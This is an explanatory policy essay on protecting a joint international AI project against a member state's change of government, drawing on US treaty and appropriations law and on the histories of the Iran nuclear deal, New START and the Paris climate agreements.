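# Protecting a joint international AI project against a change of government in a member state

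## How a new government can undo an international commitment

In a joint AI project, several states would fund and govern the building or testing of advanced AI systems. Members would spend money early in return for contributions that later governments would have to deliver. Elections can change a member's government at any point during the project, and a new government or legislature may then undo its predecessor's participation (a "reversal"), either by leaving or by staying in and failing to pay. Reversals have affected climate agreements, arms control and large scientific facilities. The most extensive record of them is from the United States, where the president and Congress can each undo a commitment alone.

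An ambitious joint project could be a laboratory, owned by the members, that trains advanced models in a data centre on one member's territory, using chips from another member and researchers from all of them. A more modest project could be a shared institute that tests models companies have already built. In either case, members would contribute more than money. They might have to grant export licences for chips, lend staff from national agencies, supply electricity, or require their own companies to hand over models for testing, and they would have to keep doing so for years.

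### The commitment problem

Suppose a partner state is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a data centre before an election in another member state, which has promised to supply chips and staff. If that state delivers them after the election, the centre is worth $16 billion to the partner. If it doesn't, the partner can recover $2 billion by using the building for something else. If *q* is the probability that the state reverses its commitment, the partner's expected return in billions of dollars is 16(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. Investing makes sense only if this is at least 10, which requires *q* to be no higher than 6/14, or about 43%.

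Suppose the chance of a change of government is 50%. If the opposition would keep the commitment half the time, *q* is 25%, the expected return is $12.5 billion, and the partner invests. If the opposition is certain to end the project, *q* rises to 50%, the expected return falls to $9 billion, and the partner stays out. In both cases the current government wants the project and intends to honour the commitment, but its sincerity does not affect the calculation because another government may be deciding in the second period.

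Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state would gain if others believed its promise, but today's government cannot promise on behalf of its successor. A project can therefore fail even if no government reverses its commitment, because partners who expect a reversal will hold back their money.

In this example, a safeguard could lower *q* by making reversal harder or less attractive, or it could raise the amount that the partner recovers. If a departing state owed the partner $2 billion, the expected return would rise back to $10 billion even at 50% odds. The weakness of such an exit payment is that the partner must collect it from the new government that has just withdrawn. The example also simplifies the partner's choices. Real partners can spend in stages, wait for the election result, or retaliate in another area of policy, and any of these would shift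 the threshold.

Robert Aymar, a former head of ITER, the multinational fusion experiment in France, argued in Physics Today's *US falters on commitments to international science projects* (2008) that partners' pledges must be strong enough to survive elections and sudden shifts in any contributor's domestic politics.

### Four routes of reversal

A state can go back on a pledge by formally withdrawing, refusing to approve funding, withholding funding already approved, or obstructing the work. Only formal withdrawal ends its membership. The other three methods lead to default, in which the state remains a member but does not pay or deliver what it promised. In the United States, different people control each method.

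**Formal withdrawal** is, in practice, the president's decision. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. Nineteenth-century presidents generally sought approval from Congress or the Senate before ending a treaty, but since the 1930s and 1940s presidents have usually acted alone, as the legal scholar Curtis Bradley recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*. On 7 January 2026, President Trump directed agencies to leave 66 international bodies as soon as possible, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). For the 31 that were United Nations entities, he defined withdrawal as ceasing to participate or to provide funding, as far as the law permits. Some of the 31 are departments or offices of the UN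 itself and have no separate membership to resign, so withdrawing from them is almost the same as defaulting.

**The power to refuse money** belongs to Congress. In the 2008 budget, Congress cut American funding for research on the International Linear Collider, a planned particle accelerator, from an expected $60 million to $15 million. The same budget removed nearly all of that year's contribution to ITER. Physics Today traced both cuts to a last-minute dispute over spending totals, unrelated to the merits of either project. Congressional leaders had to bring their bills under President Bush's spending caps, and they looked for his own priorities to cut in return. Bush was still president, but the Democrats had won control of Congress in the 2006 midterm elections, so partners who watched only the presidency would have missed the risk.

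**Withholding**, which lawyers call impoundment, lets the executive block spending that Congress has already approved. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds must propose this to Congress and may hold the funds for 45 days. If Congress has not agreed by then, the president must release them. But when funds expire at the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, a president can propose the cancellation a few weeks or days before and hold the funds until they lapse, whether or not Congress agrees.

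President Trump used this manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, against $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025. No president had done so for nearly 50 years. He used it again in September 2026, against more than $800 million of domestic spending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, considers the practice illegal (Freking, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, Associated Press, 2026).

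GAO's opinion did not get the foreign aid released. A district court had ordered the administration to commit about $10.5 billion in aid before it expired, including $4 billion that Trump had proposed to cancel. In *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), a Supreme Court majority let the administration keep the $4 billion frozen. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025), the justices thought the government had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 Act bars private organizations from suing to enforce spending laws. They also gave weight to possible harm to the executive's conduct of foreign affairs. The order was interim, so the Court may yet rule differently. The foreign-affairs reasoning is still bad for a joint AI project, because an American contribution would fall in the area where the Court was most willing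 to defer.

**Obstruction from within** needs no vote or notice of withdrawal, and the ministries and agencies that do the day-to-day work can carry it out. A relatively mild case involved the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a $1.5 billion particle detector that 16 nations spent 14 years building for the International Space Station. NASA removed it from the space shuttle's schedule in 2006 because, after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, the agency had concluded that it needed every remaining flight to finish the station. The United States had paid only about 5% of the detector's cost, but it controlled the launch. NASA's reasons were practical, and it flew the detector in 2011. A government that disliked a joint AI project could obstruct it deliberately, for instance by leaving its seats on the governing board empty or delaying export licences.

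### Four forms of American commitment

The form of an international commitment affects who must agree to it and, to a disputed extent, how long it lasts. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes the main forms that the United States uses.

| Form | Who approves it | Binding under international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting | Yes | North Atlantic Treaty (1949) |
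| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiation | Yes | North American Free Trade Agreement (1992) |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, on the basis of the office's constitutional powers | Yes | Vietnam Peace Agreement (1973) |
| Political commitment | The president or other officials, without any required vote | No | Helsinki Accords (1975) |

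Presidents also make some executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90% of the country's international agreements, although the ratified treaty is the only form that the Constitution spells out.

The word "treaty" causes confusion because its meaning is narrower in American usage than in international law. Americans normally use it for an agreement that has gone through the Senate. In international law it means any agreement between states, or between other bodies with international personality, that the parties intend to have international legal effect, as Kirgis (1997) pointed out in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. International law therefore treats ratified treaties, congressional-executive agreements and sole executive agreements alike, and a partner government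 has the same legal claim to performance under each. It has no legal claim under a political commitment, although breaking one may have diplomatic consequences.

Forms of international agreement differ in rank under US domestic law. Ratified treaties and congressional-executive agreements can have the same rank as federal statutes. Courts have placed sole executive agreements below a conflicting statute when the subject falls within Congress's express powers. Even the highest-ranking agreement gives limited protection against a later Congress, because American courts apply the more recent of the two when a statute and a treaty of equal rank conflict. Congress can therefore override a treaty in domestic law, but the United States remains bound by it under international law.

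The executive branch largely decides what form an agreement takes. Courts have never settled which agreements must go to the Senate. The State Department uses a list of factors, including the risk to the nation as a whole, the intended duration, the preference of Congress, and whether the agreement can take effect without new legislation. Several of these factors seem to suggest a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement for a long and expensive AI project, but the list is only guidance and leaves officials plenty of discretion.

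### Authorization and appropriation

None of these forms guarantees money. Federal agencies can pay only under an appropriation, a law that lets them draw on the Treasury for a stated purpose, up to a stated amount and usually for a single year. An authorization is a law that permits or directs an activity. It may name a sum Congress expects to spend, but it does not itself provide funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. Announcements of international projects often fail to distinguish the two, and a partner could easily mistake an authorized sum for secured funding.

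GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016), a manual for government lawyers, describes an authorization act as basically a directive from Congress to itself, which Congress may later follow or change. In one of its examples, Congress authorized $18 million for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, for specific years, then set aside only $15 million in a later appropriation. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, concluded in 1974 that the $15 million figure took precedence. Congress may also appropriate nothing for something it has authorized. The president cannot make up the difference because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, Supreme Court decisions prevent executive officials from compelling payments without an appropriation.

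Congress also cannot solve the problem by ordering its successors to pay, because one legislature cannot bind the next. GAO quotes the English jurist William Blackstone, who reasoned in 1765 that a sovereign legislature has no superior, and that an earlier parliament able to bind a later one would have been its superior. A law promising $2 billion a year until 2035 would rank no higher than any other statute, so the Congress of 2031 could amend it, repeal it or vote a smaller sum.

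A new Congress could also harm a joint project by doing nothing, and this may be the greater danger. An annual contribution stops unless Congress renews it, whereas a treaty stays in force until someone acts to end it. Congress can reduce the number of renewals by funding several years at a time, but a later Congress can cancel any money that agencies have not yet committed.

If the US Congress has allowed an agency to sign binding contracts before the money is appropriated, a later refusal to appropriate it does not cancel the debt, and GAO expects that the contractor would most likely recover it in court. A foreign government would probably find this harder, because American courts cannot enforce many provisions in international agreements until Congress passes a law to implement them. A partner with a sound claim under international law may therefore be unable to collect in the United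 States.

### A parliamentary comparison

Most other countries make international law the same way they make domestic law. Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, compared the procedures of nearly every country and found that almost none has an equivalent to the Senate's role under the American Treaty Clause. In Britain, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and would usually have to resign or call an election if it lost a vote on its budget. Ministers who sign an agreement can therefore expect Parliament to fund it, and a fight like the one that ended American funding for the linear collider is much less likely.

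After an election, a new British government with a working majority takes control of membership, funding and day-to-day cooperation all at once, and no separately elected branch can block it. A country with a parliamentary system may therefore be a more dependable partner between elections, but no more dependable when an election changes the government.

The protection is incomplete even between elections. Britain, too, pulled out of the linear collider, under a Labour government that had held office since 1997. It also nearly left the seven-nation Gemini telescopes before officials found the money to stay. German practice may be somewhat gentler. Albrecht Wagner, then director of the German particle physics laboratory DESY, told Physics Today that cuts there follow consultation and negotiation between parliamentary committees and the affected agencies. These are the impressions of a few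 senior scientists, and not all of them are unfavourable to the United States. Kenneth Pounds, a British physicist who once chaired a national research council, rated it 9 out of 10 as a partner over more than 40 years. Most of those interviewed also rated NASA and the National Science Foundation highly on projects costing tens of millions of dollars or less. Their complaints were mainly about large projects, and a joint AI project that built its own models would almost certainly be large.

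## The Iran nuclear deal, made without Congress

On 14 July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or Iran nuclear deal, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, a process that makes fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. In return, the other parties lifted many of the sanctions that had cut Iran off from world trade. President Obama entered the deal without winning a vote in either house of Congress, and President Trump left it less than three years later, also without a congressional vote.

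### Why Obama did not seek a treaty

The deal was a political commitment. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) quotes a November 2015 letter in which the State Department confirmed that nobody had signed the deal and that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Obama could carry out the American side without new legislation because existing laws let a president waive the sanctions. Weybrecht pointed out that a later president could use the same discretion to bring them back.

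The waivers also expired every few months. According to *Elements of Its Own Demise* (Jaffer, 2019), presidents would have to keep renewing them across at least five presidential terms if Iran complied. The deal therefore had the same weakness as an annual appropriation, because a president could end American participation by not signing the next renewal. The United States promised to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions permanently, but only after eight years, or earlier if inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The eight years would end in October 2023, after two more presidential elections.

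At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 28 July 2015, a Republican congressman asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal was not a treaty. "Because you can't pass a treaty anymore," Kerry replied. He cited the UN disability convention, which he had tried and failed to get through the Senate. Minutes later he added that the United States had no diplomatic relations with Iran, that an agreement among so many countries was complicated, and that a political agreement had seemed the easiest way to get what the administration wanted.

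*What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate* (2015), an opinion piece in The Daily Signal, countered that the Senate had approved more than 160 treaties under George W. Bush. Kerry's claim was too broad, since as a senator he had helped win Senate approval for New START, an arms treaty with Russia, less than five years earlier. But he was right about the Iran deal's chances, because it never had support from close to two-thirds of the Senate.

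In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators signed an open letter to Iran's leaders, which Tom Cotton of Arkansas released as *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*. They wrote that the next president could revoke any agreement Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen", and that future Congresses could modify its terms. Kerry replied that Congress could not change the terms because the deal would not be legally binding, according to PBS's *Kerry says Congress would not be able to change terms* (2015). His reply did not rebut the senators' point that the next president could revoke the deal.

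### What the 2015 review law allowed

Congress responded with the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, which passed the Senate 98–1 and the House 400–25. Cotton cast the only Senate vote against it. The White House had threatened a veto but backed down as support grew. The law required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it. While Congress reviewed the agreement, he could not relax the sanctions it had imposed. The review period was normally 30 days, but 60 for a deal submitted that summer.

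Congress could approve the deal, disapprove it or do nothing, and only disapproval would block sanctions relief. Obama was certain to veto a disapproval, so opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. Under the review law, 34 supporters in the Senate were therefore enough to save the deal, whereas 34 opponents can defeat a treaty if every senator votes.

Opponents of the deal never passed a resolution for the president to veto. On 10 September 2015, 58 senators, including all 54 Republicans and four Democrats, voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed (Davenport, 2015, *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*). Two more attempts failed within a week. The House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 votes to 162, with 25 Democrats joining the Republicans, but that vote had no legal effect. Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, even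 though majorities in both houses were on record against the deal.

The administration secured the backing of the UN Security Council, which endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, near the start of the congressional review. Parts of the resolution were binding under international law, but it did not require the United States to lift its own sanctions.

### How Trump left

The review law also required the president to decide every 90 days whether he could certify that Iran was complying and that sanctions relief was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's nuclear steps. On 13 October 2017, Trump declined to certify the second point. He could do this without finding that Iran had broken the deal, and his refusal did not take the United States out of it. His advisers spent the following months seeking changes from Congress and the European parties. In January 2018 he gave them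 until 12 May.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. It directed the State Department to end American participation, and the State and Treasury departments to restore the sanctions within 180 days. The State Department then revoked the sanctions waivers and issued temporary ones to give companies time to wind down their business with Iran.

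Sanctions on gold, metals and cars returned in August, after 90 days. Sanctions on oil, shipping, insurance and dealings with Iran's central bank followed on 5 November, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018), guidance from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. Trump had needed neither a vote in Congress nor the other parties' consent.

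Trump left the deal without Congress, and whether he had the constitutional power to do so is disputed. Koh (2018), in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, argued that leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as entering it did. Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, thought Congress should have had a part even in the Iran exit, because the president was using powers over foreign commerce that Congress had delegated.

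### Why the other parties could not make up the loss

Many of the restored measures were secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran even when their own governments allow it. A European manufacturer that kept trading with Iran could lose access to American customers and banks. OFAC's guidance let foreign companies collect payment for goods delivered before the deadlines under contracts made before 8 May, but later deliveries under the same contracts could bring sanctions. A company that had entered Iran expecting ten years of sales could be paid for what it had shipped and still lose most of the value of its investment.

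Iran quickly lost oil sales and foreign investment. Its crude oil exports peaked at 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018. By January 2019, tanker tracking showed less than 1 million, although other estimates were higher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran: Efforts to Preserve Economic Benefits of the Nuclear Deal* (2019). European purchases, previously more than a fifth of the total, fell to zero after the oil sanctions returned. Several foreign firms abandoned investments in Iran.

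The European Union tried to keep the deal alive. It updated a "blocking regulation" that let European firms recover damages caused by American sanctions, and it adopted an €18 million aid package for Iran. By comparison, at $60 a barrel, roughly the price in January 2019, selling 1.5 million fewer barrels of oil a day cost Iran about $90 million a day. That month, France, Germany and Britain registered INSTEX, a company meant to help firms trade with Iran without direct payments. It began with humanitarian goods, which were generally already exempt from sanctions.

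European governments could permit trade with Iran, but they could not make private companies risk their American business for it. Even SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected the Iranian banks that Washington had put back under sanctions. China could direct some of its firms to continue, and China and India kept buying Iranian oil, but in smaller amounts and under temporary exemptions that the United States ended in May 2019. A joint AI project would have a similar weakness if all its advanced chips depended on one member's export licences, because the other members could keep paying and still have no chips.

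### A penalty that applied only to Iran

The deal had a strong enforcement mechanism, known as snapback. If a party complained to the Security Council that another was seriously breaking its commitments, the Council had 30 days to vote to *continue* the relief from UN sanctions. Without such a vote, the old sanctions returned. Any permanent member could therefore restore them by vetoing the continuation, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

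Snapback, however, could restore only the sanctions on Iran. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain, but invoking snapback would have punished Iran itself. Iran's practical remedy was to stop observing the nuclear limits, which would also hurt the European parties and give them a reason to restore sanctions. The deal did not require the United States to compensate anyone for leaving.

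The United States lost some standing by leaving the deal. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback but failed, because most of the Security Council believed that a country that had quit the deal could no longer use that mechanism. The failure didn't help Iran's economy, since the American sanctions that did most of the damage were already back.

### Iran's response and the failed return

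Iran continued to comply with the deal for about a year after the United States left. In July 2019 it exceeded the deal's limit on its uranium stockpile and the 3.67% cap on enrichment. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, and most of the work needed to reach that level is done by 60%.

President Biden took office in January 2021 wanting to rejoin the deal. Talks opened in Vienna that April, came close to an agreed text in 2022 and then stalled. One obstacle was Iran's demand for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not give. He kept all of Trump's sanctions in place and sanctioned hundreds more people and entities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran: U.S. Economic Sanctions and the Authority to Lift Restrictions*, updated in August 2026. So the election of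 a president who supported the deal did not bring the United States back into it. By then Iran had a more advanced nuclear programme and good reason to doubt American promises.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 August, France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback, the deal's formal penalty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). UN sanctions on Iran returned a month later, even though the United States had left the deal first. China, Russia and Iran argued that the Europeans had no right to use snapback because they had not kept their own side of the deal.

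Removing the restored sanctions may be harder than leaving the deal was. The United States can lift its own sanctions, but ending the UN sanctions requires agreement in a divided Security Council (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, 2026).

In June 2026, after another war, Trump reached his own memorandum of understanding with Iran, promising sanctions relief. He did not submit it to Congress under the review law. Vice President Vance said that government lawyers had advised that no approval was necessary, but Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) argued that the law plainly applied. The Treasury authorized Iranian oil sales on 22 June and revoked the permission on 7 July, amid renewed fighting. Trump called the memorandum "over" the next day, so this time the same president had made and abandoned the commitment within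 a month.

### Would Republican votes have saved the deal?

Jaffer blames Obama's approach for the American exit. He argues that choosing a political commitment and going ahead despite opposition from majorities in both houses deprived the deal of legitimacy and made it easier to leave. He has a stake in the argument, since he was the chief architect of the review law as a Senate committee lawyer, but part of it is persuasive. Every Republican senator had opposed the deal, so none had to defend an earlier vote for it when Trump withdrew.

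Republican hostility to the deal led Obama to avoid a treaty and led Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, to leave it, so we cannot tell from the deal's collapse how much its legal form mattered. Trump stayed in for more than 15 months, partly because allies and some of his advisers pressed him to, so the deal had some protection even without support in Congress.

Obama had won opposition votes for an earlier nuclear agreement, the New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. The Republicans' lead negotiator, Senator Jon Kyl, wanted more money for the ageing laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. In November 2010 the administration added about $4 billion to its five-year plan for them, bringing the planned ten-year total to about $85 billion. The Senate approved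 the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, six more than it needed, though Kyl voted against it.

Trump called New START a bad deal but neither withdrew from it nor extended it. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021. Two weeks after Biden took office, he and Russia completed the single five-year extension that the treaty allowed, which needed no new Senate vote. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

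There is little evidence that the Republican votes explain the treaty's survival. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have lapsed five years earlier. Three of the 13 Republicans who voted for it left the Senate within two weeks of the vote, and only two, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, were still there in January 2021. The bargain over weapons funding gave Republicans little reason to stay in the treaty later, since leaving it would not have cut the laboratories' funding.

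Broad support has not protected other treaties. In 2019 Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved 93–5 in 1988, after accusing Russia of violating it. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. Opposition votes probably lower the risk of reversal, mostly by showing that a commitment has supporters in both parties, but this effect weakens as those supporters retire or change their minds.

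### The cost of waiting for opposition votes

If Obama had insisted on opposition support, there would almost certainly have been no Iran deal. Only 42 senators supported it in September 2015. A treaty would have needed 67, and a congressional-executive agreement would in practice have needed 60 to overcome a filibuster. Obama could have sought tougher terms to win over Republicans, but many objected to any Iranian enrichment, and Iran might not have accepted a deal that banned it. The deal did achieve something before it collapsed, since Iran largely kept to the nuclear limits for more than three years. Trump noted in his memorandum, however, that Iran had twice exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

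Winning opposition votes need not weaken an agreement. For New START, the administration won them by accepting a larger weapons budget, and did not have to reopen the limits it had negotiated with Russia. This was still a considerable concession, especially for supporters who saw the treaty as a step towards disarmament. Such a bargain is easier when the government can meet the opposition's main demand itself, but much of what Republicans wanted in 2015 could come only from Iran.

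How long a government should keep seeking opposition votes depends on how much its partners must spend before they get anything back. In the earlier data-centre example, a partner facing a 50% chance of reversal expects to lose $1 billion and stays out. Suppose that seeking opposition votes leaves only a 40% chance of concluding an agreement, but cuts the risk of reversal to 15% if one is concluded. The partner would then expect to gain $3.9 billion from an agreement, or about $1.6 billion after accounting for the chance that negotiations fail. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a slower and less certain negotiation can be worth more to partners who must build first. The Iran deal was different because its nuclear limits were valuable in each year that Iran observed them, even if the deal did not last.

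## The Paris Agreement and the climate convention beneath it

The two main climate agreements allow a closer comparison of legal forms than the Iran deal does. President George H. W. Bush took the United States into the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, after the Senate approved it without opposition. President Obama took the country into the Paris Agreement in 2016 on his own authority. President Trump has since withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice and given notice to leave the convention, each time without a vote in Congress.

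### How the United States joined

The convention set a broad objective, preventing dangerous human interference with the climate, and left most details to later agreements. Governments have to report their emissions, and they meet every year. The one numerical aim, for richer countries to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000, was not legally binding, at American insistence. Sue Biniaz, a former State Department climate lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, and the law professor Jean Galbraith recount this in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

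Governments concluded the Paris Agreement under the convention in 2015 to keep global warming well below 2°C. Each member writes its own plan for cutting emissions and submits a more ambitious one every five years. The agreement requires members to submit a plan but imposes no particular target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). Obama held that an agreement without binding targets did not need the Senate's approval, as the climate lawyer Michael Gerrard explained in Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026).

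The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group that has opposed the convention since the early 1990s, disagrees. Its *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* argues that the Paris Agreement should have gone to the Senate because of its potential cost, its duration and its dependence on later laws. These reasons resemble the State Department's own criteria for when to use a treaty. CEI adds that Obama must have known that two-thirds of senators would never agree. That is very likely true, so, as with the Iran deal, the realistic alternative to executive action was not joining at all.

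### Why the first exit took so long

| | First exit from Paris | Second exit from Paris | Exit from the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's announcement | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 | 7 January 2026 |
| Notice to the UN | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| End of membership | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 (due) |
| Days from announcement to exit | 1,252 | 372 | 416 |

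A member of the Paris Agreement must wait three years after the agreement takes effect for it before giving notice of withdrawal, and its membership ends a year after the notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of the second American exit, contains both rules.

The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump first won the presidency, so he could not give notice until 4 November 2019. In a message that the United Nations (2017) circulated to members, his administration promised to give notice as soon as it was eligible, unless it found suitable terms for re-engagement. A United Nations (2019) spokesperson confirmed that it did so on the first permitted day. The exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost, with 77 days left in his term. The United States had therefore stayed in the agreement for about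 95% of his presidency.

On his first day in office, Biden accepted the agreement again in a single sentence (*Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America*, 2021). The United States rejoined 30 days later, on 19 February 2021 (UN Climate Change, *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement*, 2021), after 107 days outside the agreement.

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the three-year minimum term had run out, whether counted from 2016 or from 2021, when the United States rejoined under Biden. The United States only had to give a year's notice. Trump's executive order said the United States would consider its obligations at an end as soon as it gave notice, but the UN applied the full year.

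The minimum term thus protected American membership only against the first election after the country joined. If a president opposed to the agreement had first taken office in January 2021, the three years would already have passed.

The United States could have avoided the Paris Agreement's minimum term by leaving the climate convention, because a country that leaves the convention automatically leaves Paris too. The convention's own three-year minimum had expired in the 1990s, so a notice in January 2017 would have removed the United States from both agreements by January 2018. The Congressional Research Service (2017) noted that this would be faster than leaving Paris alone. Trump's first administration instead stayed in the convention and, according to Biniaz and Galbraith, took a constructive part in its meetings. The minimum term worked partly because Trump chose not to use the faster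 exit. States that set up a joint AI project under an older treaty with weaker exit rules could leave the same gap.

### What the Senate's approval changed

Trump's order of 7 January 2026 to leave 66 international bodies included the convention, but did not make clear whether a formal exit would follow. The administration gave notice seven weeks later. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) lists 27 February 2027 as the date American membership ends. No other country has moved to leave the convention.

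Withdrawing from the convention, like withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, required written notice and a year's wait. Most American lawyers accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty without congressional approval when its terms allow withdrawal, although the Supreme Court has never settled the point. The Senate's unanimous vote therefore gave the convention no more practical protection than Obama's acceptance had given Paris.

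The United States will have belonged to the convention for nearly 33 years, compared with about nine years in the Paris Agreement over two spells. But the convention had no binding emission limits for opponents to attack, so the Senate's vote may have done little to prolong American membership.

### The way back

Legal form could matter more when a later president wants to return. Only members of the convention can join Paris. Once the United States has left both, a president would have to deposit a document with the UN to rejoin the convention and wait 90 days, then do the same for Paris and wait 30 days. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, calculated that a president who took office in January 2029 could complete both steps within 120 days. The United States would be back in Paris by about 20 May 2029, after an absence more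 than eleven times as long as the first. Nearly all of that time would be spent waiting for a new president rather than completing the legal steps.

The existing members could not refuse, because both agreements are open to any state that meets the conditions. A joint AI project might well have closed membership, in which case the others could demand unpaid contributions or new guarantees before letting a former member back in.

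The wording of the Paris Agreement suggests that the minimum term starts again when a country rejoins. If so, the United States could not give notice until May 2032 or leave before May 2033. This would offer little protection against a change of president, because a hostile president who took office in January 2033 could give notice at once and withdraw the country a year later, as Trump did in his second term.

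### Whether the 1992 vote still counts

Returning to the convention is simple under international law but may not be under American law. *Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith, 2020) argues that the Senate's approval of a treaty normally survives a president's decision to leave it, so a later president can rejoin without another Senate vote. Senate resolutions approving treaties do not usually include a provision that they lapse on withdrawal. Presidents already rely on old resolutions, sometimes ratifying a treaty years after the Senate approved it. And if leaving a treaty cancelled the Senate's consent, a president acting alone could undo an act of the Senate.

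Nevitt and Patel find nothing in the 1992 resolution that limits it to a single period of membership, and Biniaz shares their view. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School told Carbon Brief there was a "very strong case" for returning without a new vote, and cited two precedents. The Carter administration rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1980 without going to Congress, five years after the Ford administration moved to leave. The United States has also left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, more than once. But the country first joined both bodies under legislation passed by Congress, and Galbraith acknowledged that there was no precedent for rejoining a treaty based on an old Senate vote.

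CEI takes the opposite view. It welcomed the exit from the convention because it believes a future president can now rejoin the Paris Agreement only if two-thirds of the Senate first approves the convention again. Some supporters of climate action agree about the law. Joanna Depledge, a specialist in climate negotiations at the University of Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that the need for Senate ratification left the United States with no way back into the treaties.

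Neither CEI nor Depledge gives much legal reasoning. Their best argument is probably that the Senate consented to a single ratification in 1992 and that Bush used up that consent when he ratified the convention. They could add that those senators did not know the convention would become the gateway to Paris. Galbraith's argument seems stronger to me on the text, because the Senate often attaches conditions to its approval and could have added one here.

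No court has ruled on the question, however.

A second Senate vote would be very hard to win. Galbraith found that from 2001 through 2010 the Senate approved only one treaty over any recorded opposition, which must have been New START. A president could instead ask both houses for ordinary majorities, or rejoin by executive agreement, but Galbraith expected resistance in Congress to relabelling a former treaty in this way. If CEI and Depledge are right, the Senate's role will have made the exit from the convention harder to reverse but no harder to carry out.

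### Congress and the courts in 2026

Congress could confirm or remove the authority to return. Galbraith accepts that a new statute, or a two-thirds Senate vote to change its resolution, could remove it. On 28 January 2026, the day after the second Paris exit took effect, Senator John Barrasso and 23 other Republicans introduced a bill to prevent another return to Paris (DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026, *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals*).

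The U.S. Senate's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) would require two-thirds approval in the Senate before the country could enter or re-enter any international climate agreement. It would also ban federal spending to carry out agreements the Senate had not approved. The ban would clearly cover Paris but might not cover the convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. The bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee, and the tracker in AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) lists no further action. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it became law, a later Congress could repeal it.

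Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they have little chance of stopping the exit from the convention. They take control about eight weeks before the exit takes effect, and Trump could veto any bill to block it. Congress has passed a law against unilateral withdrawal from NATO, but not from the convention. Democrats could also try to pass a law expressly authorizing a later president to rejoin. That would remove much of the legal doubt about rejoining, but Trump could veto that bill too until 2029.

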